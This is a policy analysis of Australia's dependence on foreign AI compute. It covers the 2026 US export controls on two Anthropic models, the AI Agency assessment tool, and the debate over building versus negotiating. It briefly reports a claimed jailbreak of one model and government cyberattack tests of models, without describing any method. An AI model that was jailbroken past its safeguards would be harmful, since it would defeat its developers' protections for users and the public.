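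The framework is still useful for comparing countries, because outsiders can usually find out who owns a data centre, while the terms for holding its keys or shutting it down are often in private contracts. For a government choosing a supplier, those terms may matter more than the owner's nationality.

### The 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two American AI models by placing export controls on the models themselves, without restricting data centres or chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls in a letter on June 12 to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose two most capable models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Both were versions of the same underlying model, but Fable 5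 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a smaller group of customers.

An official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The administration had already failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

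Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable.

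As the dispute ended, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release to test for weaknesses, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks. Early testing may make another sudden withdrawal less likely, but it also gives Washington a chance to hold a model back before foreign customers see it.

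### Would compute sovereignty have helped?

None of the three levels would have kept Fable available to an Australian customer. The order applied to foreigners wherever the servers were, and Anthropic had to stop supplying the model regardless of who owned the data centre or made the chips.

The United States ranks at or near the top on all three levels, and American users lost access too. But the US government, unlike those of friendly countries, had the power to end the restriction and choose who got Mythos back first. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, points out that earlier American technology controls did not exempt allies such as Australia either. It adds that Jon Whittle, a former head of the data arm of Australia's national science agency, had warned of such a cut-off for more than a year.

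Because the framework is about compute, its three levels reasonably measure hardware, though Hawkins and colleagues also mention that governments depend on the owners of data and models. The QUT article covers this gap by listing model sovereignty, meaning AI capability that does not rely on a foreign provider, separately from compute sovereignty. It also lists data sovereignty and policy sovereignty. Policy sovereignty is a country's ability to set its own rules instead of inheriting another country's export controls.

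Domestic compute could still have had some value as a fallback. When a foreign company withdraws a better model, a country with its own accelerators can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. Few customers needed this fallback in June 2026, because they could switch to Opus 4.8. It would have been much more important if a wider order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or those of several American companies. Ownership of the data centres would also have mattered, since an open-weight model in an American company's cloud would still depend on that company being free to serve foreign customers.

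## What can a middle power such as Australia do about its dependence?

A middle power has resources and influence but cannot match the United States or China, so it has to choose which kinds of dependence to reduce. Its government can act at each of the three levels that Hawkins and colleagues describe. It can attract more data centres, help domestic companies own them, or try to change its position in the chip supply chain.

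### What each policy achieves

Attracting foreign data centres is the quickest way to secure a local supply of compute, because a foreign company pays for the buildings and the chips. Many companies are willing to invest in Australia. iTnews' *2026 Cloud Covered Report* (2026), a trade feature whose sponsors include Microsoft, reports that Microsoft plans to spend A$25 billion and expand its Azure capacity in Australia by more than 140% by the end of 2029. Amazon has committed A$20 billion. CDC Data Centres has signed a deal to develop 555 megawatts for a single American technology company, around 40% of the country's operating capacity.

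A country that hosts foreign-owned compute supplies the energy, water and land but gets little control in return. Almost all of Australia's data centre infrastructure hosts foreign-owned inference capacity, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests*.

Domestic ownership is meant instead to limit a foreign government's reach. It costs more, since a small provider can't match a hyperscaler's economies of scale. The United States Studies Centre says that Australian providers such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud are a fraction of the size of hyperscalers and that none of them hosts frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

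Several countries could instead pool their money and share a cluster that none of them could justify alone. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that pooled compute is the main thing a country needs to make its dependence reversible, because rules have little effect when the other side controls the only machines. But the members would have to agree on where to put the cluster and whose work runs first. The host country would also have legal authority over the cluster, so the other members would replace some of their dependence on Washington with dependence on the host.

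Supply-chain policy aims at the chips themselves. Almost no middle power could build a rival to Nvidia, so the realistic option is to supply something that chipmakers need. This won't help a start-up looking for accelerators this year, but it may give the government bargaining power later.

### From "AI sovereignty" to "AI agency"

Hawkins's institute, the Tech Policy Design Institute, has tried to give governments a way to make these choices across all of AI, including compute. Its November 2025 discussion paper defined AI agency as a nation's capacity to maintain "access, control, choice and leverage" across all parts of the AI ecosystem, according to ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2025). ACS, a professional body for technology workers, helped fund the project. The institute's final report, published in June 2026, defines AI agency more briefly as a country's power to shape its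 AI future.

Hodgman and colleagues give two reasons for the new term. If sovereignty is something a country either has or lacks, most countries lack it, and the word gives them no guidance on what to do. AI also has many parts, so a country may be strong in research and weak in chips.

The institute seems to have become more accepting of the term "AI sovereignty" between its discussion paper and its final report. ACS describes the discussion paper as a proposal to replace AI sovereignty with a clearer idea. The final report, *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, presents agency as a practical way to pursue sovereignty.

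Hawkins probably contributed more to the report by Hodgman and colleagues than its catalogue entry suggests, since IT Brief Australia quotes her as the institute's co-founder and lead author. Oxford researchers also took part. Razavi (2026) drew on their joint research in *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute, to explain how countries might decide where to build, partner or hedge.

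Like the compute papers, the new approach splits a vague term into parts that researchers can assess separately. It relies much more on judgement, because a rating of Australia's leverage depends on who does it, whereas anyone can check which chips Amazon rents out in Sydney.

### How the AI Agency Tool works

The tool divides AI into 103 capabilities, arranged in six layers. The draft version had 101. For each capability, the assessors first give a maturity rating, which describes how well developed it is in the country. They then give a sovereignty rating, based on four elements:

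- **Control** is the traditional meaning of sovereignty, the country's power to direct the capability itself.
- **Access** concerns international partnerships, and whether the country can get what it lacks from others.
- **Choice** concerns resilience, such as whether the country could switch to another supplier.
- **Leverage** is a competitive advantage that the country can use in dealings with others.

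Next, the assessors judge how scarce the capability is worldwide. Scarcity matters because a country gains more bargaining power from something few others have, and finds it harder to replace a scarce input it has lost. The assessors combine this judgement with the maturity and sovereignty ratings to produce an AI agency score, which Hodgman and colleagues describe as a measure of national competitive advantage. The tool then produces a prioritised list of recommended actions.

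Accelerator production shows how the steps fit together. No Australian company makes accelerators for data centres, so an assessor would find little maturity and almost no control. Access would look better, because an American ally can ordinarily buy from Nvidia. Choice would be poor, since most of the alternatives to Nvidia are also American. Australia would have to find its leverage elsewhere in the supply chain, and very few countries can produce accelerators at all. ACS reported that the institute's early findings rated Australia's agency in accelerator production as low.

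Public computing received a different maturity rating, "emerging", in the same early findings. Australia can't develop the capacity to make advanced accelerators on any reasonable budget, so it has to manage its dependence on foreign suppliers. But it could have a larger public computing facility within a few years if the government paid for one.

### Australia's results and the National AI Plan

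The institute consulted more than 250 experts for its 2025 assessment of Australia. According to IT Brief Australia, it found very high agency in eight capabilities, high agency in 58 and low agency in two. The remaining 35 fell between high and low. Hawkins told the outlet that Australia is "in a stronger position than we give ourselves credit for".

A country can have high agency scores even if its capabilities are only modestly mature, because the scores also reflect its partnerships, alternatives and bargaining position. Spatial Source reports that the assessment found Australia's AI capabilities to be at an emerging stage of maturity overall. The 66 high and very high scores are therefore better evidence of what Australia could do than of what it can do now.

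Compute is one of Australia's weaker areas. The institute's announcement, published in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter as *Research reveals Australia's AI advantages are overlooked*, calls public sector compute a critical gap. In the same announcement, Hawkins suggests that Australia could use its critical minerals to bargain for a supply of chips. Her general approach to the results is to use the country's strengths to make up for its weaknesses.

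The government's National AI Plan, published in 2025, focuses on attracting private investment. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's guide, *Australia National AI Plan 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026), the government will write national principles for data centres and help large projects get regulatory approval for the data centres and their energy sources. The plan advertises Australia's stability, land, renewable energy potential, undersea cables and access to advanced chips. Access to those chips depends on the United States continuing to allow their sale.

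The institute compared the plan with its own assessment and found "strategic silences", capabilities that the plan leaves out. These tend to be in areas where Australia has little agency. Hodgman and colleagues write that not every omission is a gap. This is reasonable, because a plan to build everything would waste money on things Australia can buy. But the comparison does list public-interest compute as a gap, according to IT Brief Australia. Australia could build this capability, and commercial data centres will not necessarily provide it, since their owners have no reason to reserve accelerators for universities or public agencies that can't pay the market price.

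In July 2026, after the plan came out, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his department. The standards could let the government attach conditions to the data centres it has been trying to attract.

### Whether to build or negotiate

Local technology companies want the government to go much further. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reports on a Senate committee hearing in October 2026, where companies and AI experts said that Australia should build domestic AI capability from the ground up instead of relying solely on American companies to train their models in the country. They asked the government to buy from local firms, and to bypass free trade agreements if necessary. There is a case for this policy, even though the companies would profit from it. A domestic provider without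 large customers can't grow enough to become a useful fallback, and the government is one of the few customers that might value domestic ownership enough to pay for it.

The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) makes a similar case but has less to gain from the contracts. Its *Made in Australia* defines sovereign AI as capability that Australians develop, publicly own, operate and control. Under that definition, none of the hyperscalers' new Australian data centres would count. *Made in Australia* also proposes a distributed network of "AI factories". In its *Submission to the inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026), ATSE asked a Senate inquiry to make sovereign AI a national priority.

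In a report for the United States Studies Centre, Hannah Merchant argues that it would mostly be a mistake for Australia to build its own AI. She compares a proposal to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years on government-owned AI factories with an estimate that developing frontier AI costs around US$500 billion. France and Canada have backed their own developers, Mistral and Cohere, but Merchant argues that both companies are falling further behind the frontier. She thinks an Australian model would be more expensive than importing the best models, and too weak to replace them if access were cut off.

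Merchant's alternative is "managed dependence". Australia would accept that it relies on the United States and negotiate better terms. It would seek access to the same models that Americans can use, and a reliable American supply of inference compute inside Australia for sensitive work. She recommends pursuing these aims through a technology agreement with the US government, memoranda of understanding with the leading AI companies, and a rule that ties approval of American data centres to commitments on access.

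Australia would need something to offer in return. Merchant suggests processed gallium, a metal the United States wants to source from outside China; land and energy for training American models; and an AI safety institute that specialises in national security. This is close to Hawkins's idea of trading minerals for chips, but Merchant sees Australia's position as weaker than Hawkins does, writing that none of these assets currently gives the country the leverage it needs.

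A written promise of access might also fail when Australia most needed it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. An agreement between governments would be a stronger commitment than a customer's contract, and breaking it would be politically damaging. But it would still be hard to enforce against an American administration that believed national security was at stake.

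Merchant's argument against building is stronger for frontier training than for inference. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can't keep pace in training but can realistically control inference, deployment, data and governance. They recommend open-weight models as a hedge. Their best example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a British and American government test on a simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. That gap is large for a cyber defence agency, but a hospital that wants to summarise patient records may hardly notice it.

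The hedge has political risks of its own, because Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models and any developer can stop releasing them. Any model Australia had already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind newer ones.

The two camps are closest on sensitive government work. Merchant wants this compute in Australia but expects American companies to run it. She also points out that Amazon will operate the government's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, due in 2027, and that no alternative platform exists at that level of classification. A modest publicly owned system would be one way to address that weakness, and it would cost far less than trying to train frontier models. It would still need American chips, but a dispute with Amazon could not shut it down.

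In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), the American think tank Brookings treats sovereignty as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make independent decisions, and looks for a balance between autonomy and interdependence. "Interdependence" implies that each side needs the other. If Merchant is right that Australia currently lacks leverage, her term, "dependence", describes its relationship with the United States more accurately.

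### What other governments have chosen

Britain and Canada have put more public money into compute than Australia has. International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) describes Britain's AI Research Resource as a multi-billion-pound programme with thousands of GPUs, and says that Canada has committed more than C$2 billion to its strategy. Australian researchers and start-ups often report waiting months for time on public machines. The article attributes its comparison to unnamed researchers and advisory groups, so it is better evidence that Australia is behind than of how far behind it is.

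These programmes mainly help researchers and smaller companies that can't get enough compute on the open market. They will not make either country independent. Canada's C$2 billion is well under 1% of the US$500 billion that Merchant cites for frontier development, and much of any such budget is spent on American chips.

The European Union relies more on rules about ownership. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four sovereignty tiers, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. The tiers are meant to keep non-European providers out of sensitive cloud work while letting governments use American clouds for routine tasks. Europe can attempt this because it has its own providers, although foreign companies run most of its AI cloud regions. Australia could copy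 the tiers, but fewer domestic companies could meet the requirements of the top one.

Malaysia has gained some choice by admitting both Chinese and American hyperscalers. If one country's companies withdraw, the other's may still be available. But Malaysia does not own the machines, and the United States could press it to drop Chinese suppliers in return for chips, as it pressed the United Arab Emirates to do. Australia is unlikely to follow Malaysia, because its security ties with the United States rule out Chinese providers for its most important work.

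### Does "agency" set a test that a government can fail?

The term "agency" appeals to governments because almost no country can claim sovereignty over AI compute, but any can say it is increasing its agency. Albanese used the words "agency" and "choice" in a July 2026 speech on AI, according to the Perth USAsia Centre, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* also offers governments ways to expand "national agency". However, a minister could use the term to describe a policy that does not change the country's dependence.

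Hodgman and colleagues deny that they have diluted sovereignty. They write that agency serves the same objectives, and that most countries cannot lead in and control every AI capability and do not need to. They also designed the tool so that others could repeat the assessment and hold governments to account.

This defence is fair, because the tool does make some failures visible. If public computing is still "emerging" in a later assessment, the government will have made little progress on a gap it knew about. The older idea of sovereignty was less useful for this purpose, because Australia would have failed every year whatever its government did.

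The overall results are easier to misuse, because a government could truthfully advertise its number of high scores even if it lacked something essential. Counting high scores treats all 103 capabilities as equally important, although many of them depend on a few others. A country with excellent researchers and good data can't do much with either if it loses its supply of accelerators, so one low score for chips could matter more than dozens of high scores elsewhere.

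Access is the hardest element to rate, because it can look secure until someone withdraws it. Australia lost access to two of the best American models within days in June 2026. An assessor in 2025 might reasonably have rated its access highly, since the two countries are close allies and the models were on open sale. Assessors could make the test tougher by estimating how long essential services could keep running after a supplier withdrew, and comparing that with a minimum set in advance. For compute, they would need to know which hospitals, agencies and companies would need a replacement, how many accelerators they would use, and whether Australia has that many under its own control.
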